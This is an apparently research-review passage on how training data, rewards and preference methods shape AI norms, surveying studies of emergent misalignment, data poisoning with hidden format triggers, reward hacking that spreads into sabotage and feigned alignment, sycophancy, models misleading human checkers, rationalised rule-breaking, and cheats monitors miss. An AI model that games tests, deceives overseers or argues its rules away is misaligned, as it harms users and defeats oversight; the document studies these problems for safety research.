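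The researchers can then exaggerate the change along the top-scoring direction and read what the model writes. They tested this only on animal preferences, and the exaggerated model began to mention the animal in unrelated answers. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. The method always returns a direction, even when the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person still has to interpret it.

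It also misses traits that affect different sets of examples in different ways. Egan and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, because a student is unlikely to inherit such a trait reliably. That may be too optimistic, since researchers studying filters that miss some bad examples have repeatedly found models that behave badly only in certain contexts.

### A few bad examples

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave malicious answers, such as praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice, to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it. Training on the same insecure code also did not cause it on ordinary test questions if the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose,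 such as teaching.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and a filter is more likely to miss it. The researchers traced much of the effect to an internal feature that resembles a toxic character. Training on bad advice seems to strengthen a character the model learned in earlier training, and that character behaves badly on every subject.

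In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the set, about 295 examples, produced at least as much misalignment, but training on a random 1%, or 59 examples, did not produce much. Both smaller sets contained only bad advice, so these results show how few bad examples can be enough when no good ones dilute them.

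Good examples seem to dilute the effect very well, though the evidence is inconsistent. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, of which 10% to 90% were wrong. Their graphs show noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the examples are wrong. But elsewhere in the paper they claim that even 10–25% increases dangerous answers tenfold, so their conclusions need care. Two of the three also work for a company that supplies training data.

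Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, give a reason to distrust the reassuring result. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when they added an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. Some misalignment remained when insecure code made up 5% of the mixture.

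Besides teaching the models to behave well, the good examples had taught them when to behave badly. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on a mix of 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes for other dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a question mentioned a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes also gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when prompted with classroom wording.

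Further training on good examples reduces misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code on their test. Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment with the Python instruction after training on 10,000 good conversations, but in only 0.41% of answers.

An even smaller share of bad examples had an effect in an experiment from Betley's group that Dubiński and colleagues repeated. The bad examples were 90 answers mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, about 3% of the total. Each gave a harmless personal detail that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in the same unusual format. After seven passes through the data, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a question asked for that format, in which case it gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies.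 A filter that judged each answer separately would have had no basis for removing any of the 90.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that a lower share of bad examples, 1–5% of otherwise clean data, can make a model substantially more dishonest. Baines and colleagues' trading dispatcher also largely stopped following its charter when 2% of the examples were bad.

However, small effects need to be compared with the effects of harmless training. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, describes models fine-tuned on unusual but harmless preferences. Among coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on another set. A result of 5% after training on a few bad examples could therefore come from fine-tuning in general. This is unlikely to explain the 22% that Dubiński and colleagues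 found, since GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers to the same prompts.

None of these experiments establishes a safe share of bad examples. That share depends on how similar the bad examples are to each other, how many times the model sees them, and whether the tests resemble them.

### Checking more than the act

If the examples include reasoning, the simplest addition would be to filter that too. The team that trained on honest programs considered removing reasoning traces that mention the tests. Before any experiment, one member guessed that halving such mentions would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models. But deleting every mention of bad conduct would also delete explanations of why an assistant refuses, which helped Anthropic's models. The filter therefore has to separate reasoning that rejects a bad act from reasoning that merely ends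 without one.

It also helps to know where each example came from, including the instructions its author received. The honest programs look harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the model was told to pass the tests by any means. The 1/Z limit on hidden habits is relative to the model with those instructions, which may already show the habit far more often than the model without them. For subliminal traits, a developer can take examples from a different base model, since these traits rarely pass between different models. Changing the base model is a poor defence against bad reasoning, however, because GPT-4o-mini's examples also increased hacking in GPT-4o.

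The share of errors depends on what the filter started with as well as on how good it is. If b is the share of bad examples before filtering, m the fraction of those that the filter misses, and k the fraction of good examples that it keeps, then the share of bad examples afterwards is

bm / (bm + (1 − b)k)

A filter that keeps all the good examples but misses 5% of the bad ones reduces the share of bad examples from 10% to about 0.6%, or from 50% to 4.8%. A share of 4.8% is within the range where researchers have measured effects. A developer can estimate the share by checking a random sample of the kept examples. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is bad, the developer has to check about 3,000 and find no bad ones.

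Even an accurate count of a filter's errors gives each one equal weight, however serious it is. Paulo and colleagues found that removing the most influential fifth of the bad advice lowered their model's misalignment from about 45% to 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55%. A standard harmfulness classifier was much worse at identifying the influential examples, and the most influential examples differed between models. Developers therefore also need to test the trained model with prompts that resemble the kinds of bad example the filter was most likely to miss.

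## What do rewards and preference judgements add, and where do they fail?

A reward can express how much worse a crash is than a lost minute, while a filter can only keep or drop an example. A reward can also correct mistakes that no demonstrator made, and take the learner beyond the demonstrators' skill. But a learner that maximises a reward will take advantage of any mistake in it.

### Pricing the red light

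If the company gives a drive 1 point for the minute that running the light saves, and takes away 1,000 for the one run in a hundred that ends in a crash, running the light is worth, on average,

1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9

points. Stopping scores 0, so a learner that starts out running one light in ten, like the town's drivers, will unlearn the habit. If the company takes away only 50 points for a crash, running the light is worth 1 − 0.01 × 50 = +0.5, and the learner will come to run every light it meets.

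A filter that drops crashes leaves 99 of the 100 red-light drives to copy. Over the same 100 drives, the reward adds 100 points for the saved minutes and subtracts 1,000 for the one crash, so the crash outweighs all the time saved.

The learner does have to experience the crash, and 100 practice runs through the light may not include one. If they don't, running the light looks one point better than stopping, so training pushes the learner towards running it. In 1,000 runs, the chance of no crash is only about one in 23,000. A simulator can supply that many runs without hurting anybody, provided its crash rate is about right.

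Practice also puts the learner in situations it reaches only through its own mistakes, such as drifting toward the kerb, and the reward scores what it does there. The benefit is less obvious for a language model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that the usual argument about recovering from mistakes doesn't seem to apply unless the model can undo what it has written.

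Letting a model revise its answers can help it handle unfamiliar rules. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a card game in which a checker responded to each answer and the model could then try again. For the same amount of computing, success under unfamiliar rules rose by about 6 percentage points with ten rounds of checking and by half a point with one.

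People can also inspect a reward if somebody wrote it as a rule. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025), the reward for a similar card game gives 5 points for a correct formula, 1 for a formula that uses valid numbers but misses the target, −2 for the wrong numbers and −3 for broken syntax. A reader can easily see that a model unable to solve the puzzle can still earn a point by using valid numbers. Finding a comparable flaw in thousands of filtered examples takes much longer. A reward fitted to people's comparisons lacks this advantage because it is a neural network that outputs a number, so people can only test it case by case.

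Finally, a reward can improve a learner without example solutions. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions with an automatic check of its answers but no worked solutions. Its average score rose from 42.7 to 50.9 on mathematics tests and from 33.8 to 43.8 on tests of other reasoning.

The learner must sometimes succeed before a reward can strengthen anything. When Chu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, every attempt at reinforcement learning failed because the model's responses were rambling and the checker couldn't find an answer to score.

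### What a comparison tells a learner

When people compare examples instead of assigning points, a well-chosen pair can isolate a norm. Suppose two drives follow the same route at the same speed, but one stops at a red light and the other runs it. If that is the only difference, a judge's preference between them must come from how they handled the light. An imitator that sees only the lawful drive can't tell which features mattered, so it copies the speed and lane position along with the stop.

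Comparisons are much worse at expressing how serious something is. If judges look only at how each trip turned out, and prefer the quicker trip unless it ended in a crash, they will prefer running the light to stopping in 99 comparisons out of 100. The crash counts as one lost comparison, however terrible it was. If the fitted score can depend only on what the driver did at the light, the Bradley-Terry formula puts running the light log(99), or about 4.6 points, above stopping. The reward with a 1,000-point crash penalty put it 9 points below.

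Judges who care about the rule itself or know the risk would avoid this mistake. The company could also ask about the gamble directly, such as whether saving a minute is worth a 1% chance of a crash.

Another problem is that combining several judges' rankings can produce preferences that no set of scores can represent. Suppose one judge ranks three drives A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Fitted to these judgements, the Bradley-Terry formula gives all three drives the same score and predicts a 50% split on every pair. Swamy and colleagues note that the formula is not a reasonable assumption when trainers pool different people's judgements, which they have to do at scale.

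### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains a model on comparisons without first fitting a separate score. It uses the formula for the best learner under a penalty of strength β, π(A) = b(A) exp(r(A)/β) / N, where b is now the model before this stage of training. Solving for the reward gives

r(A) = β log[π(A) / b(A)] + β log N

N is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from another:

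P(A ≻ B) = σ( β log[π(A) / b(A)] − β log[π(B) / b(B)] )

Training adjusts π to make the judges' recorded choices as likely as possible under this formula. This raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, with each measured against its probability before training.

At the red light, the base model stops nine times for every time it runs the light. If judges prefer stopping in 90% of comparisons and β is 1, the best fit multiplies those odds by 9. The model then stops 81 times for every time it runs the light, so it runs about 1.2% of red lights. If judges prefer stopping in 99% of comparisons, it runs about 0.1%.

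DPO controls only how the probability of the preferred conduct changes relative to that of the rejected conduct, so both can become less likely. A model might start by giving a lawful drive a probability of 30% and a red-light drive 10%, and finish with 27% and 1%. The lawful drive kept nine-tenths of its probability and the red-light drive kept one-tenth, which exactly fits a 90% preference for the lawful drive. The other 12 percentage points went to drives that nobody compared, which may be worse than either. Imitating the lawful drive would have raised its probability directly.

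### Inferring the reward from good conduct

Inverse reinforcement learning combines the two approaches. A program infers a reward from demonstrations, and the learner then trains on that reward. Swamy and colleagues trace the classical case for this method to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who argued in 2000 that a reward is often simpler than the conduct it produces. For example, "reach the hospital without hitting anyone" is easier to describe than the steering it requires.

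Many rewards fit the same conduct. If a driver always picks the option with the highest average score and always stops at the light, we can infer only that the crash penalty is more than 100 points. A crash penalty of 101 points and one of a million both explain every stop. But they lead to different choices at a quieter junction, where running the light causes a crash once in 1,000 times. Running it there is worth about +0.9 points on average if the crash penalty is 101 points, and −999 if it is a million. A fixed penalty for running any red light would also fit the recordings.

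Drivers who sometimes break the rule reveal more about the penalty for a crash. A common assumption is that the probability of each act is proportional to exp(reward). Under this assumption, 900 stops and 100 runs imply that stopping is worth log 9, or about 2.2 points, more than running, so the penalty for a crash is about 320 points. If drivers respond only a tenth as strongly to rewards, the same recordings imply a penalty of about 2,300 points. If a filter has removed the 100 runs, the data put no upper limit on the penalty, because a larger penalty always fits the 900 stops slightly better.

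*InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) applies the approach to language models. It trains a second program to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers. If D is the second program's estimate of the probability that an answer is a demonstration, the reward for that answer is log D − log(1 − D). This method needs no human comparisons, which Sun and van der Schaar describe as noisy, costly, and hard to collect for private data.

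But they also warn that a naive reward model built from demonstrations is vulnerable to reward hacking. For example, if the demonstrations happen to be longer than the model's answers, the reward model might reward length. They report strong results from testing their own version on data about helpful and harmless answers.

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, teach a norm more directly. A language model writes refusals to harmful requests in seven categories. For each category, a separate reward model learns to score these refusals above the responses of the model being trained. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores to train that model. The researchers report safer models that remain useful.

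The training treats the demonstration as the better answer even if the model's own refusal is just as good. It also weights examples by difficulty, but the paper describes the larger weights as going to easier examples in one place and to harder ones in another.

### The same task, learned both ways

The best-known comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning on language models is by Chu and colleagues. In one task, the model had to write a formula that makes 24 from four cards. In training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as the instructions explained. In a second task, the model had to find its way through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left". Both methods started from the same partly trained model and used the same amount of computing.

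Under the new rules, reinforcement learning raised success in the card game from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further imitation lowered it to 3.4%. In navigation, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitation lowered it to 1.3%. Versions of both tasks that used images showed the same pattern. The damage from imitation is more striking than the gains from reinforcement learning, which are small in the card game.

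Lin and colleagues reproduced the damage in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They found that the model had learned to ignore the instructions because they never varied in training. After imitating solutions, a Qwen model solved 98% of familiar Sokoban puzzles, but none when the instructions renamed the four moves. When the researchers showed the new names but scored the answers by the old ones, the model solved 93%, so it could still do the puzzles but was answering with the old names.

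Varying the names across examples raised success with unfamiliar names to 84–92%. Adding worked reasoning raised it to 97–100%, compared with 55–76% for reinforcement learning. The combination also did better on harder puzzles in nearly every test.

This result doesn't quite show that imitation alone is better than learning from a reward. The worked reasoning came from a model already trained on each task with reinforcement learning, so the imitator was copying behaviour learned from a reward. And in Sokoban, the competing method earned a point for making the expert's move instead of for solving the puzzle. That reward also trains the learner to imitate, so the comparison is a poor test of what rewards can add.

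Hou and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons gave imitation too little data. Their reinforcement learning model trained on eight attempts per question, while the imitation model trained on one correct solution per question. When the imitation model was given as many correct solutions as the reinforcement learning model had produced, about 39,000, its score on other kinds of reasoning came close to the reinforcement learning model's. Training it to imitate about 98,000 incorrect attempts as well closed the gap. The best mixture of data led to better results than reinforcement learning, but 90% of it came from the model trained by reinforcement learning.

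Imitating wrong answers helps, and the researchers suggest this is because an attempt with a wrong final answer still contains correct steps. That makes sense for mathematics, but it would be reckless to assume that imitating bad examples also helps with learning norms. If a driver steers well but runs a red light, an imitator would learn to do both.

Studies that stop after one pass through the training data can also underrate imitation. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that imitating long mathematical reasoning at first made models worse at some other tasks, but that after eight passes performance had recovered and often exceeded its starting level. In their own comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, imitation beat reinforcement learning on all five reasoning tests, but they didn't match the total computing. *Why Does RL Generalize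 Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the examples to narrow the gap between the two methods in models that handle images.

### Why a detour through a reward can help

Fitting a reward model first often works better than training the model directly on the same comparisons. This is puzzling, because the reward model can't contain any information about people's preferences that the comparisons lacked. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same result under ideal conditions, including perfect optimisation and a reward model that can represent exactly the same set of rewards as the learner.

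The researchers then tested both routes on writing summaries. In the first, they trained a model with DPO on human comparisons. In the second, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, used it to rank 25 new summaries of each text, and ran DPO on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as judge, the second route consistently won, and the gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers varied the amount of data.

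Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Training can find a fairly simple reward from limited data, and the learner then only has to consider conduct that scores well under such a reward. A reward model much smaller than the writing model picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size as the writing model, which fits this explanation.

The researchers also tried to make the advantage disappear. When the summaries were only two words long, so that writing was about as easy as judging, learning a reward first improved results by about one percentage point at most. It gave no improvement when summaries were scored by how many words matched a reference summary, because a judge would need to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. These results support the explanation that the advantage comes from judging being easier than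 writing, though they all concern summaries.

If the argument carries over to norms, rewards would have a larger advantage where a breach is easy to recognise but good conduct is hard to produce. For example, checking whether a car ran a red light is much simpler than driving through a city. The advantage would be smaller for a norm such as giving fair advice, because judging the advice may take nearly as much understanding as giving it.

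### Skills and norms

The four comparisons by Chu, Lin, Hou, Swamy and their respective colleagues all measure skill. The card game has rules, but a model has no incentive to break them, and one that treats a king as 10 has made a mistake. None of the studies tests whether a model refrains from doing something harmful that would help it succeed.

Ren and colleagues tested a norm, the refusal of harmful requests, but only in models trained by imitation. They trained the models on 20,480 mathematical solutions that a program had checked for correct answers. Models trained on the full reasoning became much more likely to comply with harmful requests, while models trained on the same solutions without the reasoning changed much less.

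The models often rationalised complying, for instance by stating that an answer was for educational purposes. Such rationalisations appeared in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training without the reasoning, and 67.3% after training with it. The researchers suspect that training on the reasoning teaches a model to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own refusals. A reward for correct mathematics might have a similar effect, but they did not measure it.

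Waymo's driving experiments come closer to comparing how well the methods teach a norm, because the researchers counted collisions. Combining imitation with reward worked better than using either alone.

### When a learner finds the loophole

A reward for passing tests also rewards cheating on them. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code for safety research.

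Ordinary safety training on chats then made the model behave well in chats, but misconduct persisted in agentic tasks. Preventing the cheating worked, and so did more varied safety training. Another remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which weakened the link between cheating and other misconduct. The same idea gave mixed results in the experiment on screening and penalties. The researchers had told the model how to cheat and chosen tasks that were vulnerable to cheating, so the study shows that a reward can make misconduct spread in this way, but not how often it does.

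In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests, but we can't tell from an incident alone how much training rewards contributed to it.

### Pleasing the judge

When the reward comes from people's judgements, a model can score well by producing whatever people wrongly approve of. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake above a correct one.

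In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human-feedback rewards for difficult reading questions and programming tasks, then asked people to check the answers in limited time. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted incorrect answers more often, so a developer who looked only at the approval rate would have thought the models had improved.

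Training can turn a slight bias among judges into a strong bias in the model. Suppose a model flatters in half its answers, and judges prefer the flattering answer to the honest one 60% of the time. With a penalty strength of β = 1, the optimal trained model flatters in 60% of its answers. With β = 0.1, the odds of flattery become (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model flatters in 98% of its answers. With no penalty, it always flatters.

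The same judges would do less damage if the trainer used them to filter answers. If the trainer draws two answers at random and trains the model to imitate the one a judge prefers, the rate of flattery rises from 50% to 55%. Repeating the procedure would raise it further.

### Bad rewards and bad filters

The red-light example shows the same contrast. If the company deducts 50 points for a crash, a learner with no penalty for leaving the base conduct crashes ten times in 1,000 drives. Because of the 1/Z limit, a perfect imitator crashes only once, even if the company's filter misses every red-light drive.

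That protection helps little where good conduct is rare, as complete stops apparently are in Tesla's data, whereas a reward for stopping could reinforce the few complete stops the learner makes. A reward is also easier to fix. The company can change 50 to 1,000 and train again on the same simulator, but if an imitator lacks examples of recovery, somebody has to record or create them.

Much therefore depends on which mistakes the developer can detect. A developer can detect a bad reward with a check that isn't used in training, such as a count of red-light offences, if its results get worse while the reward score improves. The check may miss a bad habit in the reasoning of filtered examples, because every act in those examples passes it. But such a habit usually starts from something in the examples, whereas a learner that pursues a reward can discover misconduct that nobody thought to look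 for.

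## Does conduct learned from examples survive later training on rewards?

Developers usually train a model on rewards after it has learned from examples, so the rewards can reinforce or weaken a norm the model has already learned. Suppose a car has learned from the 900 clean drives to stop at red lights, and the company then trains it on a reward. Deducting 1,000 points for a crash encourages the car to keep stopping, but deducting only 50 encourages it to run the light, because doing so then gains half a point on average. A reward for neat parking does neither.

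Imitation changes the conduct that later training starts from. Suppose the car runs one light in 1,000 after imitating the clean drives, while a car that imitated all the drives runs one in ten. If the company penalises departures from the starting conduct with strength β, the opposing reward multiplies the odds of running the light by exp(0.5/β). At β = 0.1 the factor is about 148, so the first car ends up running 13% of lights and the second 94%. At β = 0.05 the factor is about 22,000, and the cars run 96% and almost 100%. Clean examples therefore protect well when the opposing reward is weak relative to the penalty, but hardly at all when it is strong.

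### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested a strong opposing reward on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They first gave the model character training based on a short constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses, and favour America. They included the last two because the original model lacks these preferences, so it is easy to see whether the training worked. They trained the model on 25 million tokens of documents about the constitution, then on about 5,100 filtered examples, and finally with a reward for following the constitution.

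The researchers then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems and penalized it for answering the same requests in plain form. They tested it on 313 requests kept out of training. Before this stage, the original model refused all the plain requests but gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of the disguised ones. The character-trained models did so for at most 1.4%.

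After 60 steps of the new training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of the disguised requests and the character-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps, the figures were 92% for the original model and 85–91% for the character-trained models. Plain requests still rarely got a harmful answer. When training also rewarded answers that followed the constitution on all the other requests in the mix, the change slowed further, but the character-trained models still gave harmful answers to 65% of the disguised requests after 120 steps.

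Some of these runs started from models that had completed character training, and others from models trained only on the documents and filtered examples. Both groups had similar harm rates, so the reward stage of character training seems to have added little protection. This isn't a pure test of imitation, because OpenAI had already trained the original model to refuse plain harmful requests.

A control experiment suggests that the rule against harm did not cause the slower start. Khursheed and colleagues repeated the character training without that rule. After 60 steps of the opposing reward, this model gave harmful answers to 59% of disguised requests, within the 55–64% range of the models trained with the rule.

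A simpler explanation is that all the character-trained models, including the one without the rule, rarely answered disguised requests to begin with. The training method compares 16 answers to each request and reinforces the better-scoring ones, so a model learns little from a request where all 16 are refusals. If each answer has an 8% chance of being harmful, about 74% of requests get at least one harmful answer. If the chance is 1%, only about 15% do. A low starting rate therefore delays the model in learning that harmful answers are rewarded, but doesn't prevent it.

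In a separate run, the original model received harmful requests from a user who claimed to be one of its graders. It gave no harmful answers to these requests at first, but after 150 training steps it answered 96% of them harmfully. When the same requests came without the claim, it answered under 1% of them harmfully.

### Arguing around the rules

The character-trained models retained their constitution. By step 120, the reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers included an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One such argument was that using stolen card details was acceptable because the crime was "non-lethal". The original model often gave no justification and treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem.

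This is motivated reasoning, or arguing toward a conclusion one is already inclined to reach. Part of the difference could be that the character-trained models reasoned about their rules more often. Their reasoning described the request as harmful, or addressed whether to answer it, before about 86% of harmful answers, compared with 24% for the original model. But even among the harmful answers where the issue came up, the character-trained models narrowed the rule in 72% of cases so that it didn't cover the request, compared with 25% for the original model.

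Reminding the models of the constitution helped only a little, and most of the effect of the opposing reward remained. Putting the constitution back into the model's instructions lowered the harm rate in all 12 trained models. In other tests, the researchers began the model's reasoning with a sentence about checking the constitution, which lowered the harm rate in 11 of them.

Ren and colleagues found that such excuses also became more common without an opposing reward, in models that had only imitated solutions to mathematics problems. But combining a learned rule with a reward for breaking it seems to produce them reliably. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that such rewards could be one factor in recent incidents where agents broke rules they knew, including one in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated.

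The opposing reward did not score the model's reasoning, and the excuses stayed visible there. Developers could therefore use a monitor to alert them during training when a model is making excuses to set aside its rules.

### Do reasons make a rule last longer?

Explanations in examples and documents had helped in the experiments by Anthropic and by Li and colleagues, so rules that come with reasons might also survive later training better. Khursheed and colleagues wrote three versions of their constitution. The first gave only the rules, the second added that the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. In the third, for instance, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American systems.

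The models learned these reasons. When asked why they had chosen an American company, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. But under the opposing reward, the three versions became about equally harmful and made excuses about equally often.

This is weaker evidence against teaching reasons than it may seem. National advantage is an odd reason for not hurting people, and it has little in common with the ethical explanations in Anthropic's examples. The preference for America also often faded during later training, which would have undermined any rule that rested on it. And each constitution went through character training only once. The result does suggest that a reason can improve conduct in new situations, as Li and colleagues found, without protecting that conduct from later training that directly rewards the opposite.

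### Cheating on code

In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the original model and two character-trained models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. They then tested the models on tasks whose checks contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. The instructions told the model to stop and report any such contradiction.

On one set of these tasks, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The model whose constitution assigned the rules reached 52%, and the one with reasons based on America reached 13%. Repeated runs varied so much that the researchers don't treat that gap as a real difference. All the coding runs with character-trained models began after the reward stage of character training, so they provide less evidence about imitation than the refusal runs do.

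The rule against gaming evaluations partly survived outside programming. One test consisted mostly of short writing tasks with an obvious loophole, such as a thank-you note scored by how many words like "grateful" it contains. After the same training, the character-trained models cheated on this test about half as often as the original model. The researchers also tried mixing questions about the constitution into the coding stage and rewarding good answers. This did not reduce cheating on the programming tasks, where cheating was rewarded, but the models cheated on about 25% of the writing tasks, compared with 37% when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat instead.

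On one set of coding tasks, three language models acting as monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats than the other models'. On the 70 tasks where every model cheated, the monitors caught each model about equally often, so most of the gap came from which tasks each model cheated on. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the character-trained models hid their cheating.

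Khursheed and colleagues describe a cleaner test of imitation, which Colognese and Ward ran in 2026. They used only fine-tuning on examples to give models a character that favored cheating, opposed it or was neutral, and then trained them with a reward that encouraged cheating. According to the paper's title, character training can reduce reward hacking but also make it harder to detect. The anti-cheating models that did learn to cheat made more excuses and left more of their cheats unmentioned in their reasoning.

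A different approach is to accept that some rewards will be faulty and limit the damage. *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* proposes training a model to have a second motivation, an easily satisfied wish for a high score on the current task. In its early results, this reduces cheating when the model is in use, even though the reward reinforced cheating during training.

### Rewards that have nothing to do with the norm

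Most rewards in real training are for skills such as mathematics and programming, and do not measure compliance with most norms. Evidence is mixed on whether conduct learned from examples survives training on these rewards.

Khursheed and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they replaced the disguised harmful requests with harmless ones, so that training no longer rewarded harmful answers. Harmful answers to disguised requests rose only to about the original model's rate of 8%. This increase was much smaller than the rise to 60%, but it still erased the improvement that character training had made on those requests.

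In the second control, the researchers took two character-trained models and trained them on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that had not been made easy to cheat on. Cheating fell on one set of the coding tests, but lying rose on a test that pressures a model to say things it believes are false, from 18.6% to 25.2% in one model and from 18.2% to 22.7% in the other. With only one run per model, the size of the increase is uncertain.

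The harmless preferences show how unevenly training can erode what a model has learned. After the first control, the models still picked the listed cheeses at least 90% of the time, but their preference for American companies, learned from the same kinds of material, ranged from 19% to 89%.

A reward can also fit a norm and its rival equally well. Baines and colleagues tested this with their trading dispatcher in cases where the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When a Gemma model learned by imitating these choices, earlier training on documents about the charter raised its charter-following by 34% over a control model. When it trained on a reward for the same choices, the difference was only 8%, and both models came to favor the cheapest crew. Perhaps comparing prices is an easier way to earn the reward than applying the charter's seven clauses. In versions that reasoned before answering,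 the documents had a moderate effect that shrank slightly during the reward stage. The charter-trained model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether learned conduct survives further training for reasoning or other skills. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined training on documents about how AI systems behave. The effects of this training tended to disappear during later training for reasoning, according to Baines and colleagues. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues studied training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Khursheed and colleagues report that these effects weakened only slightly under further training for skills. The models in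 the two studies were taught different things in different ways. Schoen and colleagues were testing deliberative alignment, which normally includes a reward stage as well as examples, so the durability of the effects can't be attributed to imitation.

Tice and colleagues cite earlier research finding that language models resist further training and drift back toward tendencies from pretraining. If so, conduct learned early from a lot of text should last longer than conduct learned later from a small set of examples. Their own models, which were trained on the good documents during pretraining, kept much of the benefit through later training. But the OpenAI result suggests that documents added between pretraining and the later stages sometimes come too late or provide too little text.

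### Rewards that support the norm

The most encouraging evidence comes from Anthropic, where Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a small Claude model on rewards for harmlessness. Before this, the first version had only imitated ordinary chats and agent tasks. The other three had trained on documents about Claude's constitution, and then one on ordinary examples, one on examples of harmless conduct, and one on answers about Claude's values. The improvements from the documents and examples lasted through the reward training, and the models' conduct kept improving during it.

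These rewards encouraged much the same conduct as the documents and examples, so the experiment doesn't show that the norm would survive a reward for something else. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in settings that encourage cheating, and they say developers also need to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

Rewards that support a norm can preserve it and can also help fill gaps in what the earlier examples covered. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of the chats used for harmlessness training. The model never needed the tools, and the harmful requests stayed the same, but its conduct as an agent in the blackmail test and the two similar tests improved faster than with the plain chats alone.

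### Does a norm learned from rewards last longer?

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse order at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They used rewards to teach a model traits such as honesty and caution, then fine-tuned it on examples of bad medical advice. The rewards seem to have taught the traits, because training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness did not significantly improve results on tests of conduct.

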